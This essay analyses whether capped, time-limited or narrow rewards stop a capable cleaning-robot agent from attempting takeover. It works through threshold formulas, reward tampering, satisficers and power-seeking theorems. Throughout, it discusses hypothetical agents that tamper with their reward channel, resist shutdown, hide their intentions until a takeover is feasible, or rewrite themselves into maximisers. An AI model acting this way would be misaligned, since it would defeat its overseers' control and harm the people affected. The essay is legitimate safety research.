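# Whether a Bounded or Task-Specific Reward Makes a Powerful Learning Agent Safe

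## The cleaning robot and the claim that a modest reward makes it safe

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. The agent takes an action and receives a number, called the reward. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent so that behaviour that brought high rewards becomes more frequent. Nobody has to write down how to do the job. *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, published in The Conversation, describes the hope that an agent rewarded only for doing what people want will learn to do what people want.

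Some researchers fear that a very capable agent of this kind would try to seize control from the people who run it. A common reply is that this depends on what the agent is rewarded for, and that an agent rewarded for something modest has no reason to seek control of the world.

The example in this section is a household robot far more capable than any on sale. It plans, understands speech, uses the internet and knows roughly how its own training works. Its job is to clean one house. Each evening its owner looks around and enters a number from 0 to 1 on her phone, where 0 means she thoroughly disapproves of the day's work and 1 means she cannot fault it. This number is the robot's reward, and it is an approval reward because it comes from a person's judgement of what the robot did.

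### The terms

Training usually makes a learning agent take later ratings into account as well as tonight's. Its return is the sum of rewards over the period it takes into account. Designers often discount later rewards by multiplying each one by a factor slightly below 1 for every day of delay. If r₀ is today's reward, r₁ is tomorrow's and γ is the factor, the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … With γ at 0.99, full approval tomorrow counts as 0.99 today, and full approval in a hundred days counts as about 0.37.

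An episode is one run of a task, and reward stops being counted when the run ends. The robot's episode lasts a day if the count stops at each evening's rating, but years if the count continues until the owner sells the robot. The horizon is how far into the future the agent considers reward when it chooses actions.

The reward channel is the whole path by which reward reaches the agent. For the household robot, it includes the owner's eyes and mood, her phone, the home network and the memory cell that stores her rating. Reward hacking means getting high reward through behaviour the designer did not intend. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the example of another cleaning robot, which might close its eyes if rewarded for seeing no messes, or make messes if rewarded for each one it cleans. Reward tampering is reward hacking that changes the channel itself, as when the household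 robot writes a 1 directly into the memory cell. According to a passage quoted in *Is Global Reinforcement Learning (RL) a Fantasy?*, an agent that fixes its reward sensor at the maximum and then avoids shutdown for as long as it can has formally solved its learning problem correctly.

### The worry in its original form

The fear of takeover, meaning an AI system gaining lasting control that humans cannot reverse, started from examples like a chess-playing robot, not a household robot that receives a daily rating. Omohundro (2008) opened with the chess robot and claimed that it would be dangerous unless its designers took great care. A later text from his website, Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), gives the robot's intended goal as winning as many games of chess as possible. Most goals need physical and computational resources, and more resources usually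 allow better outcomes, so the robot has a reason to acquire them even without malice or human ambition.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) called this idea instrumental convergence: agents with very different final goals have reasons to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as survival and acquiring resources. His examples include an agent that calculates decimals of pi indefinitely and one that maximises the total number of paperclips. He concluded that such an agent would, in many situations, have reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and to eliminate threats to itself, possibly including humans.

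All of these goals are ambitious in that more resources and time would always further them, since there is always another game to win or another digit to compute. Bostrom tied some of his strongest statements to this feature. For instance, he expected an agent to place a very high value on self-improvement if its final goals are "fairly unbounded" and it is in a position to become the first superintelligence. More recently, *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that power would promote many open-ended goals, and that a badly aligned general AI would therefore have a strong incentive to disempower humanity, though it calls the argument credible rather than established.

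In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad distinguishes two claims that people base on instrumental convergence. The first is that power is valuable to agents with many different goals. The second is that it is hard to find *useful* goals for which power would not be valuable. Thorstad disputes the appeal to instrumental convergence in general, but a cleaning robot challenges the second claim in particular, because a clean house is useful and it is not obvious how controlling a government would help the robot clean it.

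### The argument

People who trust a modest reward deny, then, that the robot resembles the chess player or the paperclip maker. Their case, put as strongly as it will go, runs like this:

1. The robot pursues whatever earns it reward.
2. What earns it reward is small and local: one owner's approval of the work done in one house, never more than 1 a day.
3. Ordinary good cleaning obtains nearly all of that reward.
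4. Takeover is costly and risky, and a failed attempt would forfeit the approval the robot already gets.
5. Therefore the robot will not attempt takeover.

Suppose the robot earns an average reward of 0.95 out of a possible 1 each evening. Controlling the planet could add at most 0.05 per evening, while if it tried and failed, it would lose 0.95 for every evening it would otherwise have worked. The chess robot has more to gain than to lose, because its present wins are negligible compared with what a planet full of chess computers could supply.

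The argument is appealing partly because it assumes little about the robot's character. Even a thoroughly selfish robot would conclude that conquest isn't worth the effort and keep cleaning. The argument also doesn't require that machines lack a survival instinct. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) describes the cruder view that an AI has no reason to resist being switched off unless somebody programs self-preservation into it, and counters with Omohundro's point that survival helps with nearly any objective. A defender of the modest reward can fully accept that point. The defender claims only that, although the robot may well have some reason to stay switched on, conquest would take absurdly more effort than staying on is worth to it.

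*Safety Cases* (2024), a guide to building structured arguments that an AI system is safe, calls arguments of this kind incentive arguments. It rates their maximum strength as weak to moderate and notes that many of them rely on assumptions about what motivates the AI. The first premise of the cleaning robot argument is such an assumption.

### Who has argued it

Parts of this argument are easier to find in print than the whole. The closest published argument is *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (2019), an opinion piece in Scientific American by Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador. They argued that intelligence does not by itself create a drive to dominate. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the public exchange that followed.

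Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, answered LeCun and Zador with a toy model. An agent is rewarded only for fetching coffee. There is some chance, however small, that a human will switch the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. The optimal plan includes pressing the button. LeCun replied that the robot has no more reason to survive once the coffee arrives, and that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine open-ended objectives without safeguards. Zador disputed that the plan is optimal, arguing that killing humans is a considerable risk for any robot that isn't omnipotent, because they will retaliate.

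LeCun's remark about the coffee supports the second premise above, and Zador's remark about retaliation is close to the fourth. But neither man relied on a ceiling on reward or on an owner's approval, and LeCun put at least as much weight on safeguard terms in the objective, the ability to correct the objective later, and specialised AI systems to police the others, so it would be wrong to credit him with the five steps.

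In the model as Russell described it, pressing the button has no drawbacks and cannot fail, and Zador was right that real attempts would have drawbacks and could fail. But the coffee robot's reward is about as modest as a reward can be, one cup and nothing else, and the agent still has a reason to disable the human. A small goal therefore does not remove the incentive, and any safety has to come from the drawbacks outweighing it, which is a question of degree. In *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, TurnTrout similarly complained that the two sides should have been debating how *probable* it is that seeking power is optimal, given the environment and one's beliefs about the agent's objective.

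### Where each premise is exposed

The first premise is a claim about what training produces. Training strengthens whatever behaviour brought high ratings, rather than giving the agent a goal directly. A robot could end up pursuing the ratings themselves, clean rooms, or something else that happened to go along with good ratings during training. If that something else is an ambitious goal, the ceiling of 1 a day does not restrain the robot, because it limits only the ratings, which the robot is not pursuing.

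The second premise may be false, because an agent with local goals may still have reason to act far away. Bostrom argued that a superintelligence that cared only about its home planet would still have reason to harvest the rest of the cosmos, to build computers that work out better uses of the planet and defences to guard it. The same argument can be made about an agent that cares only about one house. Bostrom's version, though, assumes that a technologically mature agent needs very few resources to expand, and he granted that expansion may often not be worth the investment for agents without such technology.

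Tampering threatens the third premise. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) starts from the defenders' hope that an agent which gets high reward only for completing a task must learn to complete it, but points out that designers cannot guarantee that completing the task is the only way to get high reward. An agent that had taken over the world could take control of its own reward and keep it at the maximum for the rest of its lifetime. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that the reward available after a takeover could be so much greater that the agent might pursue reward beforehand only as a cover. That claim seems strongest when reward has no upper limit. Our robot already gets 0.95 out of a possible 1 on a typical evening, so tampering could add at most 0.05. But tampering could also secure a reward of 1 on evenings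 when the owner is in a foul temper, and on all the evenings after she would have replaced the robot with a newer model.

The fourth premise weakens as the robot gets more capable, and capable robots are the ones people worry about. Zador's own statement was conditional on the robot not being omnipotent. *Safety Cases* predicts that sufficiently superhuman systems could subvert the incentives meant to constrain them. The premise is weaker still if the robot is patient. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes an AI that hides its intentions and waits until it has a workable plan, and the risk such an agent faces today does not indicate the risk it will eventually face.

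### Four things that "modest" can mean

People may call a reward modest because its amount is capped, it counts only over a limited time, the task is narrow, or a human judge gives it. These properties are independent, but they are easy to confuse in the household robot's case because it seems to have all four.

A cap on the amount makes the reward bounded, but a cap on each day's rating is different from a cap on the total. A reward can also be limited in time but not in amount. For example, a trading program might earn one point per dollar of profit until the count closes at the end of the day. It is still rewarded for making as much profit as possible before then.

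A time limit works by making slow plans useless. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) proposes an agent that chooses its actions only for the current episode's reward and cannot affect the outside world until the episode ends. By the time any plan to gain power outside could succeed, the rewards it was meant to raise are already fixed. The time limit and the isolation would provide this protection whether the task was narrow or broad.

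Of the four properties, narrowness is the weakest reason to consider an agent safe, at least when it is the reward that is narrow. The standard examples of dangerous goals are narrow goals without a stopping point. Omohundro's chess robot is rewarded for only one kind of work, as is any agent with a task-specific reward, and computing pi is about as narrow as a task can be. *Bounded AI might be viable* proposes a different kind of narrowness, in which systems are confined to a domain of application so that people can reason reliably about their possible effects. That restricts what the system can do, whereas a reward for cleaning does not restrict what a robot with an internet connection can do.

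Having a human judge sets no limit on amount, time or subject. An agent running a company for its board's approval, for example, has a human judge and an enormous job. The judge can mark down conduct that no one thought to forbid, but she also becomes part of the reward channel. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes a hypothetical humanoid robot controlled by AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a reward-maximising agent, that might manipulate or threaten its teacher to get more reward.

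Of these four, the household robot has a daily cap, a narrow task and a human judge, but no time limit unless somebody adds one. LeCun's answer about the coffee does not apply here, because fetching coffee ends when the cup arrives, whereas dust comes back. Hyvärinen (2022), in *Painful intelligence*, remarks that AI systems and humans usually pursue their drives without limit and never conclude that they have achieved enough. A robot that maximizes the sum of its evening ratings fits this description. Perfect evenings would earn it about 3,650 points in ten years and about 36,500 in a century, and without a time limit the total has no ceiling unless later ratings are discounted.

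## How a limit on reward changes the gain from taking over

Whether the household robot would try to take over depends on what it has now, what it could win and what it could lose. Suppose it has two options. It can cooperate, which means cleaning and collecting its ratings, and this is worth C to it. Or it can attempt a takeover, which is worth M if it succeeds and F if it fails. If the attempt succeeds with probability p, its expected value (the average of the two outcomes, weighted by how likely each is) is pM + (1 − p)F. The robot prefers the attempt when

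pM + (1 − p)F > C

Rearranging gives a threshold for p:

p > (C − F) / (M − F)

Below the threshold, the robot does better by cleaning. In terms of odds, it does better by taking over only when p/(1 − p), the odds of success, exceeds (C − F)/(M − C), the ratio of what it would lose by failing to what it would gain by succeeding.

Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, made an early version of this comparison for AI systems that could plausibly, but not confidently, threaten humanity. He argued that such systems have less motive for conflict and less chance of winning it, and suggested building systems whose demands take few resources to satisfy.

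The philosopher Joe Carlsmith analyzes the same decision in words in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024). Four of his five factors correspond to C, M, F and p. The fifth is inhibition, the AI's dislike of what it would have to do along the way, such as lying or killing. Carlsmith also points out that M has to be the value of the takeover actually available. You might gladly accept a flourishing kingdom as a gift but not want it if you could win it only by destroying it in the process.

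Two readers of his essay disagreed about how large C would be. One argued that cooperation is worth more than people assume, because an AI could sell its labour and lawfully buy a huge number of paperclips, while wars are wasteful and can be lost. The other expected a powerful AI to place almost no value on any harmless alternative, since its values would barely overlap with ours. A modest reward is partly meant to settle this dispute by design, because the robot's owner can make C large if the robot really does want ratings.

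### What the cap does

Raising M lowers the threshold. If the chess robot expects to win 10,000 games honestly but could win a trillion after a takeover, and failure would leave it with nothing, it should attempt the takeover at any chance of success above one in a hundred million. A cap on total reward limits M, so attempts with such low odds are no longer worthwhile.

The threshold depends on how close ordinary work comes to the cap, not on the height of the cap by itself. If the owner rated the household robot out of 1,000 instead of 1, C, M and F would all be a thousand times larger and the threshold would stay the same.

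For example, suppose the robot works for 365 days and earns 1 point each evening if its owner approves and 0 if she disapproves. She approves on 97% of days, so cooperating is worth about 354 points, while a successful takeover is worth 365. If a failed attempt gets the robot scrapped at once, F is 0 and the threshold is 354/365, or 97%, a chance of success that few takeover plans would have.

If the same robot had an owner who approved on only 40% of days, cooperating would be worth 146 points and the threshold would fall to 40%, even though the task and the cap had not changed. A badly designed rating scheme or a clumsy robot would have the same effect.

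The 97% figure also depends on the robot losing all its reward if it fails. The robot with the satisfied owner might instead try something discreet, such as copying itself to another computer. If it would lose only 10 points if the owner noticed, it would be risking 10 points to gain 11, and its threshold would be about 48%. Penalties for failure raise the threshold. If the designers could make failure worth −365 to the robot with the grumpy owner, its threshold would rise from 40% to 70%.

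### Reward after the planned shutdown

So far the robot's objective has counted only reward from its one year of service. Suppose it also counts reward after the planned shutdown on day 365, with a discount factor of 0.9999 a day. If the robot cooperates, it receives nothing after that day. If it takes over, it can keep itself running and receive full reward indefinitely, which is worth 1/(1 − 0.9999), or 10,000 points. Cooperating for the year is worth about 348 points after discounting. The daily cap and the owner's satisfaction are unchanged, but the threshold is now about 3.5%.

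With F at 0, the threshold in this version of the example is a(1 − γᵀ), where a is the share of days on which the owner approves, γ is the daily discount factor and T is the number of days until shutdown. The result is very sensitive to γ:

| Daily discount factor | Value of cooperating (C) | Value of takeover (M) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 95 | 100 | 95% |
| 0.999 | 297 | 1,000 | 30% |
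| 0.9999 | 348 | 10,000 | 3.5% |

The robot in the first row is very hard to tempt into taking over and the robot in the last row is not, even though a designer might regard all three factors as roughly 1.

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) finds a similar dependence on patience in a more general model, in which humans may shut the agent down and confronting them has a finite cost. For any fixed shutdown risk and cost, the agent gains from confrontation only if its discount factor is above a critical value. The paper also adopts a convention that the incentive is effectively neutral if confrontation would improve the agent's utility by less than 5%. The robot with the satisfied owner and no interest in life after day 365 therefore has no meaningful incentive by this measure, because even a guaranteed takeover would raise its total reward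 by only about 3%. But an agent that strictly maximises reward would still take over for a 3% gain if doing so had no cost or risk.

The threshold also changes over time if the robot values later reward. On its last evening, cooperating is worth 0.97 points and a successful takeover is still worth roughly 10,000, so a one-in-ten-thousand chance of success is enough to justify an attempt. The robot could therefore clean impeccably for 364 days and then attempt a takeover, so the owner could infer little about the last night from a year of good behaviour. Whether designers can train an agent to ignore everything after a fixed date is a separate question, studied under the name of myopic training.

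### Adding more limits

Discussions of limited goals often follow the same pattern. Someone proposes a goal that sounds safe, and a critic describes how a superintelligent agent could satisfy the wording and kill everyone. The proposer adds a restriction, the critic finds another loophole, and after a few rounds they conclude that the exercise is hopeless.

A defender of limits can reply that this conclusion doesn't follow, because each of the critic's plans may be harder to carry out than the last. If takeover would succeed with 99% probability under the first goal, 90% under the second and 80% under the third, each revision is making the goal safer, and the players should keep revising it. Taking over the world requires more capability if the system must also obey a set of restrictions. More capable systems are harder to build, so early ones are more likely to lack the extra capability.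 Enough restrictions would then make a successful takeover by an early system very unlikely.

The defender's first restriction is a bounded goal. An AI that runs a paperclip factory and is told to make exactly one paperclip has little reason to revolutionise physics, because it already has a machine that makes paperclips. Many open-ended orders can be given as bounded ones. "As cheaply as possible" can become "for less than this amount", and "make success as likely as possible" can become "make success at least this likely". If the owner later wants more paperclips, she can run the system again.

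The second is a time limit, which rules out slow plans and so restricts deception. An agent that cares only about the next month cannot gain from behaving well for twenty years while it prepares. The owner can divide longer jobs into pieces that each take less time than a takeover would.

The third is a penalty for deaths. The agent earns nothing for its paperclips once its actions have caused a single human death, however many lives it saves. The designers could have the agent estimate before each action whether it will kill someone or shorten people's lives, and regularly reconsider everything it has done so far. The agent could try to subjugate people without killing them, but it would be extraordinarily hard to imprison, freeze or sedate several billion people without one dying by accident, by suicide or in an escape attempt. And if people knew about the penalty, anyone could trigger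 it by killing someone and announcing that the AI was the reason.

Each of these limits has loopholes, so the defender combines them. The agent is now ordered to build at most a million paperclips, for less than $10,000, within a year, without causing any death or shortening the lives of any group by more than ten years. With only the bounded goal, the agent might hide and gain strength until nobody could interrupt its work, but now it has just a year. With only the time limit, it might release self-replicating machines that go on destroying things after the deadline, but those would kill people, which the order forbids. With only the penalty for causing deaths, it might flee to another planet and develop a way to freeze the Earth instantly. It is unlikely to manage that in a year, and it would have no reason to keep the Earth frozen afterwards.

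Critics reply that restrictions fail together, because those that come from human minds may share the same blind spots. If a wall of red bricks has a 50% chance of being breached, adding a wall of blue bricks does not cut the chance to 25%, because whatever gets through the first will probably get through the second. Similarly, medieval France could not have made itself safe from a modern army by adding archers to its pikemen. The defender answers that some restrictions don't depend on out-thinking the attacker. For example, conquering medieval France in one second, including preparation, is close to impossible for almost anyone. The defender adds that people build these systems and can inspect them, whereas the French could not inspect the minds of an invading army.

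The defender is right about the one-second limit, but few useful jobs can be done in one second. Critics also object that an agent that considers only the next minute will plan badly, and that one restricted to small goals can't solve problems that nobody knows how to break into small pieces. Developers might then prefer a less restricted competitor. The defender replies that developers also want to avoid lawsuits and runaway machines, and that even very generous limits help. Capping production at a trillion paperclips would inconvenience almost nobody, but it would reduce the agent's potential gain from conquering the universe by dozens of orders of magnitude. A time limit of a hundred years would supposedly have a similar effect.

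The threshold formula shows that this last answer is much weaker than it sounds. If the factory would make a billion paperclips through ordinary work, a cap of a trillion leaves the threshold at 0.1%, while a cap of two billion would raise it to 50%. Likewise, if the household robot's designers plan to shut it down after a year but let it count reward for a hundred years without discounting, its threshold is about 1%. A generous limit therefore deters an agent only if its chance of success is very small. To deter an agent with a realistic chance, the limit has to be close to what ordinary work achieves, and the complaint about usefulness applies to limits that tight.

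As a side effect, the death penalty also lets any stranger wipe out everything the agent would otherwise earn, which gives the agent a reason to control strangers. Whether it acts on that reason depends on how likely such sabotage is and how safely the agent could prevent it. The defender admits that the argument covers only which goal to choose and leaves open how to get that goal into the machine. For example, a carelessly designed time limit that depends on the computer's clock gives the agent a reason to change the clock.

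### Making more certain of a capped reward

Even when an agent's reward is capped, the agent can still raise its chance of getting the maximum. The best-known example comes from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, describes an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it seems to have made them, it still gains more from becoming surer that there are ten than from doing nothing, because its sensors may be faulty or its memories false. Bostrom calls the result infrastructure profusion, in which the agent turns most resources into equipment for its goal at humanity's expense.

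*A Little Puzzle about Termination* considers an agent that runs one test after another. Each test is worth much less than the one before, but the agent continues "so long as there were no alternative action with a higher expected utility". For the household robot, checking might mean rereading the memory cell that holds tonight's rating, guarding might mean installing locks and a backup power supply, and removing threats might mean dealing with burglars or with the shop that sells the next model.

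This objection is correct about the direction of the incentive, but the threshold still applies. If the agent is already 99.9999% sure of its ten paperclips and would lose them in a failed takeover, the takeover must be more than 99.9999% likely to succeed to be worth attempting, even if success would make the agent completely sure. Carlsmith makes this point about a version of the example with a single paperclip. He says that even a 1% chance of the AI being shut down and its paperclip destroyed would make world conquest much less appealing. He thinks the silliness of the example shows how little Bostrom imagines an AI would have to risk or give up to take over.

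In a later essay, Carlsmith notes that if an AI could take over very easily, by many different routes, it would need to see only a slight advantage in doing so. He finds it disturbingly plausible that the first superintelligent agent would be in this position if AI capabilities rose extremely fast, though he thinks people may well be able to prevent this, partly with the help of other AI systems. Greater intelligence could make takeover easier, but it could also reduce the gain from it, because a smarter agent may be surer that it has counted its paperclips correctly.

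Takeover is only the most extreme way for an agent to make its reward more certain. Buying a second or third camera carries hardly any risk. The agent loses almost nothing if such a step fails, so even a small gain in certainty can justify it. An agent could accumulate a worrying amount of equipment this way without ever making a risky bid for power.

### When a small cost of effort is enough

The natural remedy is to penalize effort. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for making ten paperclips and loses 0.001 each time it checks its count. It starts out thinking there is a 1% chance that the count is wrong, and every check removes nine tenths of the remaining doubt. The first check reduces the doubt from 1% to 0.1%, which raises the expected reward by 0.009, more than the penalty. The second would raise it by only 0.0009, less than the penalty, so the agent stops after one check. In general,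 another precaution is worthwhile only if the increase in the probability of reward, multiplied by the size of the reward, exceeds the penalty.

An agent's other goals can deter it from taking over, as an explicit penalty can. Carlsmith imagines someone who cares about making one paperclip and about spending the next week with their family. If conquering the world to recheck the paperclip would take them away from home for a month, they will probably stay home and accept a little doubt about the paperclip.

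Deadlines help if they are definite. An agent told to deliver milk as soon as possible has no reason to take over first, because that would delay the milk, but it could still take over afterwards to verify the delivery. An agent told to deliver the milk within the next ten minutes has nothing left to pursue once that time has passed, unless it also cares about being certain later that the milk was delivered.

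More surprisingly, a recurring task can also help. An agent that has to make ten million paperclips every year puts next year's production at risk if it tears up the Earth to recount this year's. People might resist, or the upheaval might wreck the factory. Either is surely more likely than a counting mistake that remains after thousands of recounts. Similarly, the household robot has a reason not to demolish the house while checking today's cleaning, because it must clean there again tomorrow.

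A small penalty therefore answers the objection when the remaining doubt is tiny and the penalty grows with how much the agent does. If the gain from taking over is substantial, the penalty hardly matters. The robot whose owner approves on 40% of days could gain 219 points from a successful takeover, so a penalty of a thousandth of a point per action will not deter it. The penalty is also too small if there is a serious risk that somebody will switch the robot off before it finishes, because the robot would gain far more from preventing that than from removing a tiny doubt.

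The penalty also has to cover work done on the robot's behalf. If the designers penalize the robot only for its own electricity and motor wear, it can write a short program that does the checking on other people's computers, and it is penalized only for writing the program. A penalty that covered everything done on the robot's behalf would prevent this, but somebody would have to measure what had been done and trace it back to the robot.

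### Agents that settle for good enough

Another response is to build an agent that settles for a good enough result. The economist Herbert Simon observed that people often satisfice, or choose an option that is good enough. A satisficing agent accepts any plan whose expected reward reaches a set level. Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) gives the example of an agent that values every paperclip equally and has a target of nine as its expected total. It stops making and counting paperclips once it is 90% sure that it has made ten.

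Satisficing differs from capping reward. One of Armstrong's readers illustrated this with a gamble that has a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of producing 10¹⁰¹ paperclips. Its expected yield is ten paperclips, so a satisficer with a target of nine can accept it, even though it will almost certainly end up with none. An agent whose reward stops increasing at nine paperclips would reject the gamble, because it values the huge prize no more than nine paperclips. The satisficer judges a gamble by min(E[x], 9), where E[x] is the expected number of paperclips, while the capped agent judges it by E[min(x, 9)]. The capped agent therefore keeps trying to make nine paperclips more certain, whereas the satisficer stops once its expected yield reaches nine.

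A household robot could combine the two ideas, with capped ratings and a target of 350 expected points for the year. Ordinary cleaning for the satisfied owner yields 354, which meets the target. A takeover with a 96% chance of success also meets it, because 0.96 × 365 is just over 350. The rule accepts any plan that meets the target, so it provides no way to choose between these two.

In this respect the satisficing robot is less safe than the maximising one. The maximiser would reject the 96% takeover because cleaning is worth more, but the satisficer would accept either plan. Lowering the target makes more harmless plans acceptable, but also more takeovers. With a target of 200, a takeover that is only 55% likely to succeed is good enough.

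The robot's behavior therefore depends on how it chooses among the acceptable plans. If it picks the first one it thinks of, it will probably clean, because cleaning is an obvious way to earn a rating for cleanliness. If it picks at random from a long list, the risk depends on what share of the plans are dangerous. Suppose dangerous plans outnumber safe ones ten to one. A filter that removes 90% of the dangerous plans and none of the safe ones still leaves an even chance of picking a dangerous one. Quantilizers, a related design, choose at random from the higher-rated actions in a specified range.

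*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) describes agents that aim for an expected total inside a target range, which can cover several quantities at once, and then use performance and safety criteria to choose among the ways of reaching it. For the household robot, the range might be 340 to 355 points, and the safety criterion might be to disturb the world as little as possible. Cleaning would do better than takeover on that criterion even if both gave an expected total in the range. But the safety would then come largely from that criterion, so the designers would still have to define what counts as a disturbance.

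### Whether a satisficer turns itself into a maximiser

Armstrong mainly argues that a satisficer might not remain one. He imagines an agent that can rewrite its own program. Whatever its goal, it can expect a maximiser to do at least as well as a satisficer, since a maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected value and a satisficer sometimes doesn't. (He excludes situations in which others punish the agent for being a maximiser.) If reaching the target requires a complicated strategy and rewriting itself is simple, the agent's easiest option is to become a maximiser and work out the strategy afterwards. Armstrong concluded that, unless the designers carefully prohibit this, people should assume that satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers.

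A reader supplied a case in which a satisficer can meet its target only by rewriting itself. Sally, a satisficer on a game show, has a target of nine expected paperclips. The show begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she turns those down she gets ten. Sally knows she will accept the nine because nine is good enough, so her expectation before the toss is 8.5, which is below her target. If she rewrites herself as a maximiser, she will turn down the nine and get ten, which raises her expectation to nine.

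Another reader pointed out that Sally could get the same result by choosing her whole strategy in advance and sticking to it. Armstrong agreed, but took this to mean that such a satisficer would already behave like a maximiser in many situations. The reply was that this holds only when nothing short of maximising reaches the target. When several strategies reach it, the agent can still choose among them in its original way.

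That reply seems right, and if so, the title of Armstrong's post is too strong. A satisficer whose ordinary work already reaches its target has no need to change itself. The household robot expects 354 points from cleaning, so a target of 350 gives it no reason to rewrite itself. A target of 360 would, because ordinary cleaning would no longer be enough. Even at 350, however, the rule still permits the robot to rewrite itself, so Armstrong's warning about what designers fail to prohibit still applies.

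How much harm this would do depends on the new maximiser's goal. If it maximises the same capped ratings over the same year, it is the robot from the first calculation, which would attempt a takeover only if its chance of success were above 97%. The outlook is worse if the robot leaves itself unchanged and builds a helper. The quickest helper to write might be one that gathers resources and maximises cleanliness with no cap or end date, and it could carry on long after the robot had reached 350 points and had no incentive to do more.

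## Whether small tasks give an agent reason to seek power

The threshold for attempting a takeover depends on how much the agent would gain from one. People who expect that gain to be large for almost any agent often rely on instrumental convergence, which has a weak form and a strong form.

The weak form of the claim is that some power helps with most goals. The household robot can't clean with a flat battery, and a second battery would let it clean for longer. The strong form is that most goals favour enough power to disempower humanity permanently. The argument that the cleaning robot is dangerous depends on the strong form. Someone defending the robot has already accepted that it has some reason to stay switched on, and can also accept that it has reason to get a second battery, because it would still be using the power to clean the house.

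Thorstad (2026) also points out, in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, that an agent won't always do what would help it achieve a goal. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Anyone arguing for the strong form therefore has to show that agents would pursue power, and would pursue it far enough to disempower everyone else. A robot that cares only about its ratings has none of these other values, so the dispute in its case is about how much power is worth having.

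Several researchers have tried to settle the matter with mathematics.

### Taking resources from regions the agent ignores

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) model a universe divided into regions. At each step, an agent distributes its resources, which include matter, energy and technology, among the regions and takes an action in each one. The resources it puts into a region determine what it can do there, and its actions may use up resources or produce more. The agent scores each region by its final state and chooses the plan with the highest total score.

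The theorems rely on a "cheap lunch", a plan for one region that returns whatever it uses and produces something extra. Building solar panels is an example, because the panels eventually return the energy used to make them. Suppose people live in region H and the agent doesn't care what happens there.

1. If a cheap lunch in H is compatible with one of the agent's best plans, then at least one best plan takes resources from H.
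2. If those resources allow a better result elsewhere than the agent could achieve without them, every best plan takes resources from H.
3. The second result still holds if the agent cares somewhat about H, provided that the gain elsewhere is larger than the most that H's state could matter to it.

Their example is a universe made of bits. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which destroys the bit and yields one unit of energy, or spend one unit to turn a 0 into a 1. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Suppose H contains four bits and the agent's own region contains four 0s. If the agent leaves H alone, it has to burn two of its own 0s to turn the other two into 1s. If it burns the four bits in H instead, it can turn all four of its own 0s into 1s.

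Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that a superintelligent machine with no preferences about humans would leave us alone only if our resources weren't worth the effort of collecting them. They find this implausible, since every square metre of land receives roughly 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day. The far greater energy available in space wouldn't protect us, because the agent could take both. It would trade with us only while trading gained it more than force would.

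A reward for cleaning one house seems to be the indifferent case, because it gives no weight to anything outside the house. But the second theorem applies only if outside resources would improve the result. If the robot can earn a perfect rating every evening with the electricity and detergent it already has, outside resources would not help, and only the first theorem can apply. Some of the robot's best plans might then strip the neighbourhood of resources, while others would leave it alone.

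If the robot earns 0.95 and the neighbours' electricity would raise that to 0.96, the model predicts that the robot will take the electricity. But the agent in the model knows what every plan will achieve, so it never considers a takeover that might fail. The model therefore omits the chance of success and the loss from failure, which are both in the threshold formula. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their model shows what an ideal maximiser would do and cannot show when an agent with limited abilities would start to behave the same way.

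In his earlier paper, Thorstad accepts the theorems but doubts that they add much. He finds it unsurprising that an agent indifferent to humanity would treat it badly, just as he grinds coffee beans every morning without worrying about their welfare. He also argues that moving resources between regions is ordinary and often right, so the authors would need to show that an agent would move enough of them to disempower humanity. He adds that designers choose the weights, and that the agent would move resources into H if they gave it a large weight. They could also cap the agent's utility, or multiply the value of each act by the estimated probability that humans would judge it morally non-catastrophic.

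The household robot already has a daily limit. Giving weight to everyone else's welfare would be a bigger change, because the reward would no longer be for cleaning alone. The owner's approval might partly protect other people, since she would presumably give a low rating to a robot that stole from the neighbours, but she can penalise only what she finds out about.

### Counting the rewards that favour staying on

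In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) keep the environment fixed and examine which actions are best under different rewards. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns as much reward as possible.

In this example, the household robot starts in the hall. It can let someone switch it off for good, or it can go through a door and settle permanently in either the kitchen or the study. Each of the three outcomes has a fixed reward per step, and the robot maximises its average reward over unlimited time, so what happens on the way doesn't matter. The table lists every way of assigning rewards of 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes. Its last column is for a satisficer that picks at random among the outcomes worth at least 3.

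| Off | Kitchen | Study | A maximiser chooses | The satisficer switches off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Off | Half the time |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Off | Half the time |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Kitchen | Half the time |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Study | Half the time |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Kitchen | Never |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Study | Never |

The maximiser stays on in four of the six cases. Whenever being off has the highest reward, swapping that reward with either the kitchen's or the study's makes staying on best, so each reward function that favours shutdown can be matched with two that favour staying on. This holds for any three different numbers. If the robot could settle in 99 places instead of two, shutdown would be best in only one case in a hundred.

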